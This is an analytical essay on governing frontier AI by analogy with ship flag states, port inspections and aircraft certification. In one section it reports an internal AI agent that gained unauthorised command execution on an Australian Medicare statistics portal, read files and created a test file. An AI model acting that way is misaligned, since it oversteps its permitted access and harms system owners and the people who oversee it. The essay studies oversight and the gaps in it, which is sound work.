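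|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates (training) | The data centre is on its territory | Inspect the site or require a permit for the next training run | The finished weights may already have left |
| United States (ownership) | The company is American | Order the company to test, change or withdraw the model everywhere | It may have no law requiring this, or no wish to use one |
| Singapore (hosting) | The servers are on its territory | Seize records or shut the servers down | The company can run another copy elsewhere |
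| Brazil (use) | The customers and victims are on its territory | Prosecute the fraud, fine the company or block the service | The company's staff and most of its assets are abroad |

The United States comes closest to being the model's flag state, because it has legal authority over the managers who decide what happens to the model. But it doesn't have a flag state's duty to investigate serious accidents. If a Liberian tanker caused a serious spill off Brazil, Liberia would have to hold an inquiry and cooperate with Brazil's. No AI treaty obliges the American government to investigate a model when it does harm in Brazil.

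International law does contain a more general duty. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho cites a 1928 arbitration award for the principle that a state's exclusive authority over its territory brings an obligation to protect the rights of other states there. Brazil could invoke that principle against the UAE, the United States or Singapore. It would then have to argue about what each government knew and what care it should have taken, since the principle doesn't specify inspections or a reporting deadline.

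An AI model's lack of nationality also has an advantage for Brazil. A coastal state normally has to leave a badly run tanker on the high seas to its flag state, but Brazil can block an AI service within its borders without deferring to the US government. Several governments may act on an AI model, but none is obliged to. This helps a large country with a valuable market and hurts a small one whose market the company can do without.

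If the company publishes the weights, ownership also matters much less. The United States could still punish the company, but the fraudster's copy might be running on a rented server in a fifth country.

### The Medicare portal

Australia faced this problem in 2026. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that a minister released in parliament. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. Australian eastern time on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out a task in many steps) was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme.

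The agent found a way to make the portal's server carry out instructions without an account or password. OpenAI said the agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and that Richard Marles, the defence minister, said the portal held aggregated statistics.

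OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing its agents' past activity. The company told Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after recording it, by emailing an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff at Services Australia, which runs the portal, opened the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email arrived. Australia was therefore responsible for some of the delay, and its systems had also failed to detect the intrusion in June.

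Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in New York. He said Australia had expressed its "extreme concern" to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and complained about the late notice, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). If a ship had been involved, Australia could have reported the facts to the ship's flag state, which would have been obliged to investigate.

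Australia could ask OpenAI for logs, an explanation and assurances about future tests, and OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence in its first email. Forcing the company to comply would be harder. Australia's computer-crime laws can apply to conduct abroad with results in Australia, so the location of OpenAI's servers is not a complete defence. But the basic offence of unauthorised access requires a person who intended the access and knew it was unauthorised, and OpenAI says its models took actions the company did not intend. If Australian police opened a criminal case, they could request evidence under Australia's legal assistance treaty with the United States, and American authorities would handle the request.

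Australia's strongest influence over foreign companies comes from its market. Its ban on social media for children under 16 binds large American companies because they have Australian users. The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. But a law that applies only to products on sale in Australia would miss a case like this one, because the agent was not a product and nobody in Australia had used it. The law would have to cover what a company's systems do to Australian computers, including during training and internal tests.

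### Could AI companies move to lenient states?

Shipping gives some reason to expect that an AI company facing expensive tests at home would look for a government that welcomes its investment and scrutinises it less. A study reported by Euronews (2025) found that ships struck off one register for breaching sanctions can often obtain a new flag. Panama's fleet shrank by 1.9% after the country expelled shadow-fleet ships and set age limits for newly registered ships, according to Lloyd's List. An AI company could also weaken a law just by threatening to leave.

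The opposing argument is that frontier AI developers have few places to move. Most are American or Chinese, with a few exceptions such as Mistral in France. A shipowner can change flags with some paperwork and keep the same crew, cargo and route. A frontier developer could also move its legal headquarters, but its researchers and data centres would still be in the United States or China and subject to local law. To escape that law, it would have to move its researchers and find another country with enough electricity and tens of thousands of advanced chips, whose export the United States restricts.

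The second argument is currently the stronger one for training the next frontier model, but it may weaken as other countries build the necessary infrastructure. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and its partners announced a very large data centre in Abu Dhabi, although an American company that trains there is still American. The argument is already weak for running a model, because this takes so few chips that many countries have enough. Someone who wants to sell access to an open-weight model without its safeguards has many possible havens, even if the original developer doesn't move.

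Concentration also has a drawback. If nearly all frontier developers answer to two governments, other countries depend on those governments being willing to act, and the rivalry between the two gives each a reason to go easy on its own companies. Like the Baltic states when a tanker passes under a genuine Russian flag, the other countries would know which state was responsible but would have trouble getting it to act. In the next few years, this seems a more serious risk than a frontier company moving to a small, lenient state.

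### A local representative instead of a flag

The EU can reach foreign AI companies without waiting for their home governments. Article 54 of its AI Act requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU, by written mandate, before putting a general-purpose model on the European market. The representative must check that the provider has drawn up the required technical documents and met its other obligations under the Act. It must also keep a copy of the documents for ten years, give the AI Office information on reasoned request, and cooperate with regulators. If the representative believes the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why.

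The EU's requirement that foreign AI providers appoint a local representative replaces part of what nationality does for ships and aircraft. A regulator knows whom to contact and can find key documents within its own jurisdiction. In some ways the rule is better than a flag, since a provider can't satisfy the EU by choosing a lenient home state. But the representative doesn't control the model and can't order engineers in California to change it. The EU also acts only for its own market, so a provider may need a representative in every large jurisdiction that adopts the same rule. Foreign airlines must also name a local agent in the United States to receive official notices, but the state of registry still has to oversee the aircraft.

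The duty to appoint a legal representative works if the company wants to stay in the market and the government can block it. Brazil's Supreme Court blocked the social network X in August 2024 after X failed to name a representative there. The court lifted the ban in October, after X had appointed one and paid its fines.

A downloadable model is harder to keep out of a country. In January 2025, Italy's privacy regulator questioned DeepSeek about its chatbot, and the company replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The regulator ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data, but anyone in Italy could still download the weights. Article 54 of the EU AI Act requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there, but it exempts providers of open-source models unless the model poses systemic risk. The EU therefore has no representative to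 contact about many smaller open-weight models from abroad.

A similar rule in Australia would have given officials someone to question in September 2026, but it would not have helped them in June, when they did not know about the breach and, as far as the released documents show, neither did OpenAI.

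## Ports and airspace as points of control, and what AI has instead

If a government neglects its ships or airlines, other governments can still refuse to let them into their ports and airspace. AI has several possible points of control between the chip factory and the user's computer, but most of them get weaker as the model gets closer to the user.

### How the United States and the EU refuse airlines

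The United States decides whether to trust foreign airlines partly by assessing the governments that oversee them. The FAA began doing this in 1992, according to Cozen O'Connor's *FAA Modifies International Aviation Safety Assessment Program* (2022). Its assessors judge a country's oversight rather than each airline. They check eight parts of that oversight against ICAO standards, including aviation law, technical staff and how the country resolves safety problems, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*.

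The FAA puts a country that passes in Category 1 and one that fails in Category 2. Under the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, an airline from a Category 2 country may keep its existing American flights, with closer surveillance, but may not expand or change them. An airline with no American flights may not start any. Either airline can get around the restriction by "wet-leasing", or hiring an aircraft with its crew, from an authorised American or Category 1 airline. The exception makes sense because a regulator the FAA trusts is then responsible for the aircraft.

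India's airlines lost out in this way because of their regulator. In December 2012, ICAO auditors raised two significant concerns about Indian oversight. India resolved them by August 2013, but the concerns had prompted the FAA to do its own audit, and the FAA moved India to Category 2 in January 2014. The main finding was a shortage of flight operations inspectors, according to Hindustan Times' *US FAA to assess India's aviation safety oversight*. India regained Category 1 in April 2015.

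The FAA completed another audit of India on 20 November 2026. ETV Bharat's *FAA Completes Audit Of India's Aviation Safety Oversight Standards* (2026) reports that the result will take at least a few months. The result of the October 2021 audit took a year and a half. But the prospect of a downgrade led India's regulator to act before the auditors arrived. It carried out two rounds of airline inspections, found serious problems and told the airlines to correct them.

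The EU's sanction is harsher because an airline banned under its Air Safety List cannot fly to, from or over the EU. In November 2026 the bans covered 154 airlines, 126 of them from 16 countries whose oversight the European Commission considers inadequate, according to KT Press' *All Tanzanian, Congolese Airlines Banned From EU Skies* (2026). A country-wide ban applies to good and bad airlines alike unless the Commission makes an exception, as it has for two Angolan carriers. Here too, banned airlines can still wet-lease aircraft, according to the European Commission's *EU air safety list*, and the hired aircraft may carry their branding.

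Kyrgyzstan's airlines were on the EU's first list of banned carriers in 2006 and came off it only in June 2026. To help get the ban lifted, the country's regulator had recently suspended the certificates of five airlines, leaving seven, according to ch-aviation's *EU lifts ban on Kyrgyz carriers, adds Air Express Algeria* (2026). Reform was slow, but the ban kept Kyrgyz airlines out of European airspace from the first day, whether or not Kyrgyzstan improved.

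### How port inspectors choose and detain ships

Port inspectors check individual ships, though a ship's flag affects how often they do so. Nine regional agreements coordinate the work. The Paris Memorandum of Understanding (MoU) has 28 members in Europe and Canada, which carry out about 17,000 inspections a year, according to Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency (2026). The Tokyo MOU has 22 members around the Asia-Pacific.

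Under the Paris agreement, port authorities use a shared database to see which ships are due for inspection. It classes every ship as high, standard or low risk. The Danish Maritime Authority's *Ship risk profile* lists some of the criteria, which include the ship's own detentions and the records of its flag, its shipping company and the private body that surveys it. The database updates every night, so a bad inspection in Spain can change a ship's risk class before the ship reaches Denmark.

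Paris MoU's *Selection scheme* sets the intervals between inspections. A high-risk ship is due five to six months after its last inspection, a standard-risk ship after 10 to 12 months, and a low-risk ship after 24 to 36. If inspectors in Rotterdam check a high-risk tanker on 1 January, other members may inspect it again from 1 June, and from 1 July they must inspect it at its next port call. A serious enough new problem triggers an extra inspection straight away.

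Inspectors check things like safety equipment, emergency drills and crew conditions. They record any breach of the rules as a deficiency, which the ship has to correct. If the deficiencies are serious enough to endanger the ship, the people aboard or the sea, the inspectors detain the ship until it can sail safely. A ship with a bad enough record can also be banned from the region's ports. When the Paris members tightened their rules in 2011, they set the first ban at a minimum of three months, with longer bans for repeat offenders and a permanent ban the fourth time, according to Baird Maritime's *New port inspection regime for 2011*.

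In 2025, Tokyo members carried out a record 35,546 inspections, covering about 66% of the ships that visited the region. Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025* records deficiencies in 23,230 of those inspections, or about 65%, but only 1,255 detentions. In the same year, Paris MoU (2026) members refused access to 19 ships. The two regions' detention rates have recently moved in opposite directions:

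| Year | Paris MoU detention rate | Tokyo MOU detention rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4.25% | 2.91% |
| 2023 | 3.81% | 4.32% |
| 2024 | 4.03% | 3.71% |
| 2025 | 4.18% | 3.53% |

Inspectors deliberately visit risky ships more often, so these rates don't measure how much of the world fleet is unsafe. High-risk ships accounted for 41% of the Tokyo inspections in 2025. A rising rate may mean that ships are getting worse or inspectors are getting better at choosing unsafe ones to inspect.

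Inspectors who go aboard also find problems that certificates don't show. In late 2025 the two groups ran a joint campaign on ballast water systems, which stop ships from carrying invasive species between seas. Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Tackles Fraudulent Certificates* (2026) reports that the Paris members mostly found the paperwork in order, but that often the systems didn't work properly or the crew didn't know how to use them.

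### Why refusing entry works

An aircraft has to land and a ship has to dock to earn money from a country's trade, so officials know where to inspect them. The ship or aircraft they inspect is the same one that could cause an accident.

Delay is also expensive. If a cargo ship earns $15,000 a day, a ten-day detention costs its owner $150,000 in lost income before any repairs. The port authority can impose that cost without winning a lawsuit in the owner's home country. A shipowner who expects detention to cost more than maintenance has a reason to fix the ship before it arrives.

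For AI policy, the most useful feature of control over ports and airspace is that one government can protect itself without the others. The EU banned Tanzania's airlines without a vote at ICAO or Tanzania's consent. Passengers flying over Europe are no less safe if another region lets those airlines in.

The committee that runs the Paris agreement on port inspections acknowledged in 2026 that inspections can't deal with ships that intentionally avoid its members' ports, as many tankers carrying sanctioned oil do. Even so, a tanker that avoids European ports can't deliver its oil there, whereas an AI model can serve a European customer from anywhere with an internet connection.

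### Chip factories

The first place a state could stop a frontier model is the factory that makes the chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's. No port handles a comparable share of world shipping. The chips' finest circuits require extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United States, whose technology both companies use, can therefore cut almost any developer off from new chips of this kind.

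This control has held fairly well. ASML has never had permission to ship one of these machines to China, and Chinese factories have had to make AI chips with older equipment. But in 2024 a firm that takes chips apart found a TSMC-made component in an AI processor from Huawei, a Chinese company that the United States had cut off from TSMC in 2020. TSMC stopped supplying another Chinese customer, Sophgo, whose order matched the component. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei.

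Even perfect control at the factory would limit only how many chips a developer can get. A chipmaker can't tell whether a chip will help train a safe model or a dangerous one, and cutting off new supplies doesn't affect the millions of chips already in use. Ansari also warns that the concentration in chip manufacturing is likely to be temporary. Other suppliers may catch up before the tamper-resistant meters that could make chips more useful to inspectors are developed and widely used.

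### Chip exports and smuggling

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it tightened the rules a year later. Haydn Belfield, a researcher cited by Ansari, calls this the beginning of a non-proliferation regime for such chips. Trager and colleagues would enforce safety rules by denying chip exports to countries without certified oversight and banning imports of goods made with those countries' AI.

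An export licence is a one-time check at the point of sale. Ansari points out that the American controls include no way to verify who uses a chip afterwards or to detect its resale through a third country. The controls also don't stop a restricted company from renting similar chips in a foreign data centre or combining many weaker ones.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. The range is wide because nobody has a reliable count. The middle estimate of 140,000 chips would be enough for fourteen clusters of 10,000, each able to reach the EU's training threshold in about a month.

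In December 2025, American prosecutors announced that a Houston company had pleaded guilty in a scheme involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. They alleged that others in the scheme had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people with diverting servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia, and alleged that they had set out dummy servers for inspectors to find. Serial numbers and inspection visits make smuggling harder, but servers are much easier to fake than airliners.

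Export policy can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The H200 is much more powerful than the chips Nvidia had been allowed to sell in China. A safety regime that relied on chip exports could be weakened in any trade negotiation between the two countries.

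#### Checking where a chip is

A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering a coded message from a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so the time the answer takes sets a limit on the distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, could not respond in under 17 milliseconds. Its owner could delay the response to make the chip look further away, but couldn't make it look closer.

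In May 2025, members of both parties in the US Congress proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to include some form of location check in controlled chips. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had developed location software for its newest chips, but customers could choose whether to install it, and a smuggler presumably wouldn't. Someone who extracted the secret code from a chip could also answer the location check from elsewhere, and a chip that goes offline doesn't respond at all. Regulators could treat a missing response as suspicious, but they would still have to find the chip.

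One of the designs that Ansari reviews would work more like a port call. Each chip would be licensed for a set number of calculations, and once it had used them up, it would stop working unless its owner obtained a new licence. A government could refuse that licence wherever in the world the chip was. The circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. Like the meters, however, this design has no working prototype, and states that buy American chips may not accept an off switch under foreign control.

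### Large data centres

A data centre is a better target for inspection than a chip shipment because it stays in one place. The host state can require a permit, send inspectors or cut off the power. Its power use also makes it hard to hide. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need 7 megawatts before cooling. Ansari notes that infrared images can reveal undeclared data centres by their heat.

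Finding a data centre doesn't show what its computers are doing, since climate models and drug simulations also use a lot of power. According to Ansari, no published study has measured how often power monitoring would mistake such work for AI training. A developer can also split training across several sites or cloud companies, which makes it harder to recognise. Identity checks by cloud companies would help if the companies shared what they learned.

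A 2023 US executive order required reports on computing clusters able to perform more than 10^20 operations per second, until its revocation in January 2025. That threshold equals about 100,000 H100 chips at their rated speed. Running at 40% of that speed, such a cluster could reach the EU's training threshold in about three days, so a developer willing to wait a month could have trained an equally large model on a cluster far too small to report.

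Data centres are still the most promising point of control for training a frontier model, because a state can inspect those in its own territory without cooperation from the rest of the world. But the state has to be willing to do so, and other states can't do it instead, as Brazil can't inspect a data centre in Texas. Inspecting data centres also fails to control users who only want to run a model, since they may need only four H100s, which use about as much power as an electric kettle.

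### The company's servers and the EU's new powers

A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can cut off users or withdraw the model, and the states where it has staff or servers can order it to do so. In March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked Italian users, made several changes, and restored the service about four weeks later. The order worked much like the detention of a ship in port. One government acted alone, and the company lost access to a market until it fixed enough of the problem to get back in.

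Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had a similar power over general-purpose models. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can tell a provider to restrict a model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. It can first have its own staff or independent experts evaluate the model, and can demand technical access to it. It can accept binding commitments from the provider instead. A provider that disobeys risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

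The EU's power to restrict access to its market is the closest AI candidate to port state control, because the EU doesn't need the agreement of the United States or China and can make disobedience expensive. But the EU has no equivalent of the six-month window for a high-risk ship, so the Commission doesn't have to examine a particular model on a particular date. A harbour master can physically keep a ship at the quay, while the Commission relies on the company to change its own servers or on national authorities to block them. Market restrictions also can't stop an agent that is still in internal tests, like the one in the Medicare breach.

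Control of the company's servers also does not fully prevent customers from using its models' answers to train other models, a practice called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to train their own. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation, but distillation is possible whether or not the accusation is true, because it requires only a model's answers, which any customer can buy.

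### Blocking a service on the network

If a company ignores an order, a government can tell internet providers to block its website and app stores to remove its app. When a Brazilian court ordered a block on the social network X in 2024, some users still reached it through virtual private networks, which make a connection appear to come from another country, although the court had threatened to fine them. That September, X moved its traffic to a different network service, and many Brazilians could briefly use it again until the new service helped to isolate X's traffic.

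Still, X gave in. Most people won't go to much trouble to reach a blocked website, so blocking can work as a commercial penalty against a company that depends on advertising or subscriptions, even if some users get around it. Blocking has to meet a stricter test as a safety measure, because fraudsters and people planning attacks are among the users most willing to pay for a private network. Port inspections don't have this problem, since a badly maintained ship can't get past the harbour any more easily than a well-maintained one.

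### Downloaded weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a government can tell the sites that host them to remove the files, but it can't reach copies people have already made. Meta had a similar problem in 2023, after it gave researchers restricted access to its first Llama model. Within about a week, someone had put the weights on a file-sharing network, and Meta's requests to take down copies didn't recover the weights.

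The 200-gigabyte compressed version of Llama 3.1 405B takes about 27 minutes to download on a one-gigabit connection and fits on a pocket-sized drive. To stop it at the border, customs officers would have to search every laptop and monitor every internet connection. The Commission's power to recall a model covers open-weight models too, but a recall would mainly stop new downloads from well-known sites and deter companies from using the model in their products. That would protect many ordinary customers, but anyone who had kept the file could still use it.

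### How much time control of closed models buys

Controlling a closed model, whose weights stay on the company's servers, delays the spread of a dangerous capability only until someone publishes an open-weight model with the same capability. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well on many standard tests, followed 16 months later. OpenAI previewed the next big step, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek published R1, a comparable model, just over four months later.

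In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged closed ones by about three months on average, using an index that combines many tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated four to eight months that December. If the gap is still similar, keeping a new capability on company servers delays its release to everyone by about three to eight months. A regulator that takes three months after a closed model's launch to test it and order its withdrawal might then gain only a month.

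The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Developers can train models to score highly on well-known tests, so an open-weight model may match a closed one's scores without matching its skill at, say, a long cyberattack, in which case the true delay is longer. Open-weight developers may also be learning from closed models' answers, as Anthropic alleges, so a regulator who held back a closed model before its launch would slow them down too. But the lag is an average across many skills, and an open-weight model could reach one dangerous skill early.

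The lag also depends on companies continuing to give expensive models away. Western regulators don't control whether the leading Chinese developers publish their weights. The lag could grow to years if those developers stopped, or disappear if one of them published its best model on the day it finished training.

A few months' lead helps more against some dangers than others. If a closed model is good at finding flaws in software, its developer can give it to the companies that maintain browsers and operating systems, which can fix many of the flaws before an open-weight model finds them. Hospitals and power companies that take a year to install updates would still be exposed. If a model could help someone make a pathogen, a few months would not be enough to develop, test and distribute a new vaccine.

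## Fixed uses and testable requirements

A regulator that can block an aircraft or an AI model from release still has to decide which tests to require. Aviation authorities can write precise tests because they know what an aircraft is for and the conditions it will operate in. Nobody has a comparable description of how people will use a general-purpose model.

### How a known use becomes a test

An airliner carries people between runways within a flight envelope, the range of speeds, altitudes, weights and manoeuvres its designers planned for. Engineers can use the envelope to calculate the largest load the wings should meet in service. American and European rules require the structure to carry one and a half times that load for at least three seconds, and manufacturers usually check this by bending a full-size wing in a rig. Another rule requires that everyone aboard can get out within 90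 seconds using half the exits. Ship rules are similar. Under SOLAS, the crew must be able to launch the lifeboats even when the ship leans 20 degrees to one side.

To get a type certificate, a manufacturer agrees with the regulator which requirements apply to the design and how it will show that the design meets them. It then supplies calculations and the results of ground and flight tests, which usually takes several years. The certificate comes with a data sheet of limits, such as maximum speed and number of passengers, which pilots can find in the flight manual. An airline that wants to exceed these limits needs a new approval, so aircraft are used much as the regulator assumed when it approved the design.

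### The one-in-a-billion target

Some requirements limit how often something may go wrong. For large aircraft, a failure that would kill many people and probably destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as about one in a billion per flight hour. No single failure may cause such an accident, however unlikely it is.

European guidance on the rule explains where the number came from. Historically, serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share:

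10^-6 × 10% ÷ 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour

The figure of 100 was a guess, so the target is a sensible convention. Still, the target gives engineers a definite number to design for, and the targets for less severe failures are less strict.

Test flights can't show that an aircraft meets the target. If failures happen at random at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(-λn). The highest rate that would still give a 5% chance of a clean record is therefore:

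λ = ln(20) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

Under the rule of three, statisticians who observe n hours without a failure can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n per hour.

| Worst effect of the failure | Target per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major: less safety margin, more work for the crew | 10^-5 | 300,000 | C |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10^-7 | 30 million | B |
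| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10^-9 | 3 billion | A |

A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years to complete three billion hours. Airbus flew its A350 for about 2,600 hours before the aircraft got its type certificate in 2014. On their own, 2,600 hours without a catastrophic failure show only that such failures happen less than about once every 870 hours. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, applied the same reasoning to flight software in *The infeasibility of quantifying the reliability of life-critical real-time software* (1993). Strictly speaking, a significant change to the software also restarts the count of hours.

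### What aviation relies on besides testing

Engineers fill the gap partly with physics. They know how aluminium fatigues and how air flows over a wing, so a few well-chosen tests can confirm a calculation that covers thousands of other conditions. A wing that holds at the highest load will also hold at lower ones. (Fatigue needs its own tests.)

They also use redundancy. Suppose two independent computers can each control a function, and each fails about once in 100,000 hours. The chance that both fail in the same hour is 10^-5 × 10^-5, or 10^-10, which is below the target. Engineers can test one type of computer for 300,000 hours by running many units in parallel, then calculate the chance that both computers fail.

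The calculation depends on the two computers failing independently. If one failure in a thousand has a cause that disables both, such as a flood or a shared software error, the computers fail together at a rate of 10^-8, ten times the target. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes how safety engineers look for these shared causes. They use fault trees to work back from an accident to the combinations of failures that could produce it, and they also work forward from each component's known failures. An engine that breaks apart, for instance, may cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once.

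Software doesn't wear out, but every copy contains the same mistakes. Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, therefore controls how companies write software. At level A, developers have to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the code back to a requirement, and run tests that exercise every decision in the code. DO-178C doesn't measure a failure rate for software, so *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) claims too much when it cites the standard as evidence that regulators can set verifiable, quantitative safety thresholds for very complex systems. Regulators accept a strict development process because they can't measure a rate as low as one in a billion. They can also use decades of in-service accident rates to check whether this approach works.

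### Machine learning in the cockpit

Machine learning strains this system even when the task is narrow. Suppose a neural network locates the runway in camera images. Its developers can state the requirement, but they don't write the rules by which the network meets it, and they can't point to the weights that carry it out. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes an earlier technical study that describes the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic".

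The same paper attributes part of the problem to networks not always giving the same output for the same input. That is less convincing for aircraft, where developers can freeze a network before installing it. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, say in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a frozen network's outputs are neither random nor unpredictable. They put more weight on the lack of readable logic. They also point out that a common check on software tests loses its value for neural networks. In ordinary code, an untested branch may hide an error, so testers check that their tests have run every part. In a neural network, almost any input uses every neuron to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage and reveal almost nothing.

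The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been working on an alternative since its first AI roadmap in 2020. Applicants must define an operational design domain, a precise list of the conditions in which the system will work. For the runway finder, this might include daylight, visibility, distance, approach angle and the types of runway. They must then show that their data represents those conditions and that the network performs well in all of them.

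*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) reports that EASA wants evidence of no safety gaps inside the domain and suggests dividing it into boxes and checking each one. Splitting three conditions into ten ranges each gives 1,000 boxes, but splitting ten conditions this way gives ten billion, most of which will probably contain no test data. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) states that no finite set of tests can prove a network correct across a large range of inputs.

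Mathematical proof can sometimes cover cases that tests miss. Researchers used a program called Reluplex to prove ten properties of early networks for ACAS Xu, a system that helps drones avoid collisions. Each network had five inputs and 300 neurons. Nobody can do the same for the whole behaviour of a language model with hundreds of billions of weights, and even writing down the property to prove would be hard.

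#### EASA's current proposals

EASA published its first proposed AI rules on 10 November 2025. They cover systems that assist people or work with them. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that they leave generative AI, such as chatbots, for later. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the agency still had to respond to public comments on the first proposal. The industry standard expected to accompany the rules is also unfinished, and *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

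In June 2026, EASA also released the third version of a non-binding concept paper. EASA's announcement says the new version adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. But the paper covers only narrow AI, meaning systems with specific jobs in defined contexts. Artificial general intelligence "falls outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified", according to a passage quoted in *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay about the paper. The essay adds that EASA would consider off-the-shelf language models, with strict limits on how critical their task may be. EASA would then be approving a function that contains a language model, in an aircraft it already regulates, rather than approving the model for everything else it can do.

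Regulators have started with tasks where a mistake does little harm. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA as saying it would initially accept only systems trained in advance on labelled examples, and none at the two most critical levels, A and B. The 2026 concept paper discusses more methods, but it isn't an approval. In the United States, the FAA agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to certify a small neural network that suggests a cruising altitude. They chose it because it was level D, less critical than any level in the table, and the pilot could ignore the suggestion. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected Europe's first approvals to be for runway overrun alerts, followed by systems that detect other aircraft.

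This caution is reasonable, but it limits what AI regulators can learn from aviation. Aviation regulators have spent years working out how to approve small, frozen networks that each do one task, but they have no method to pass on for approving a general-purpose model.

### A model with no complete list of uses

In a September paper, EASA (2026) suggests that national regulators ask anyone who wants to use AI in aviation what task the system should support, where the boundaries of its intended domain are, and what it should not be used for. The maker of a system that finds runways can answer these questions in a few pages. The developer of a general-purpose model can list popular uses and ban some others in its terms of service, but its customers will keep finding new uses.

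The number of possible inputs is also enormous. A typical language model has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, so there are about 100,000^20, or 10^100, possible 20-token prompts. Most are nonsense, but testers can't tell in advance which of the rest will produce a dangerous answer.

An answer that is correct for one user may be dangerous for another. A model that explains how a toxin affects the body may be helping a medical student or a poisoner. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that needs limits on its force when it works with frail people in a care home. In a factory, the main precaution for the same robot may be a reliable way to disable it before maintenance. They consider it difficult to analyse even an electric car motor, which only has to turn wheels, without knowing whether the car will have one, two or three of them.

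Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that lawmakers developed tools such as audits and impact assessments for task-specific AI, like a program that predicts whether a borrower will repay a loan. The developer can test the program for its intended use by setting aside past loans whose outcomes are known, running the program on them and counting the wrong predictions. Another evaluator with the same data can repeat the test.

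A general-purpose model has no single task that sets a target for testing, so evaluators test broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions that don't much resemble the work people give the model. Results can also change with the wording of a prompt or further training. Wang and colleagues conclude that rules aimed at the model itself tend to be broad but shallow, because the features all its uses share, such as size and training compute, are weak indicators of the harm any one use might cause.

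They are right about most ordinary uses. A general reasoning score can't show whether a model will treat job applicants fairly, since that depends on the instructions, the applicants and what the employer does with the answer. Their argument is weaker for abilities that would be dangerous in almost any setting, and they allow an exception for severe risks.

### What tests of a model can establish

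When developers and outside testers assess dangerous abilities, they mostly ask whether the model could do serious harm if it tried or if someone asked it to, and whether its safeguards would prevent that. McDermid and colleagues describe Google DeepMind's "critical capability levels" for autonomy, biological threats, cyberattacks and AI research, at which a model may need stronger protections. They know of no underlying safety science for such models comparable to the study of how faults combine in machines.

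Evaluators can test for a biological threat by asking one group of people to plan a task with the model's help and another to plan it without. Anthropic ran such a test on Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Its *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* reports that participants who used Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high on plans for acquiring biological weapons as those with only the internet. The groups were small, and the test measured planning rather than the ability to produce a weapon. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed its danger threshold, and released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards.

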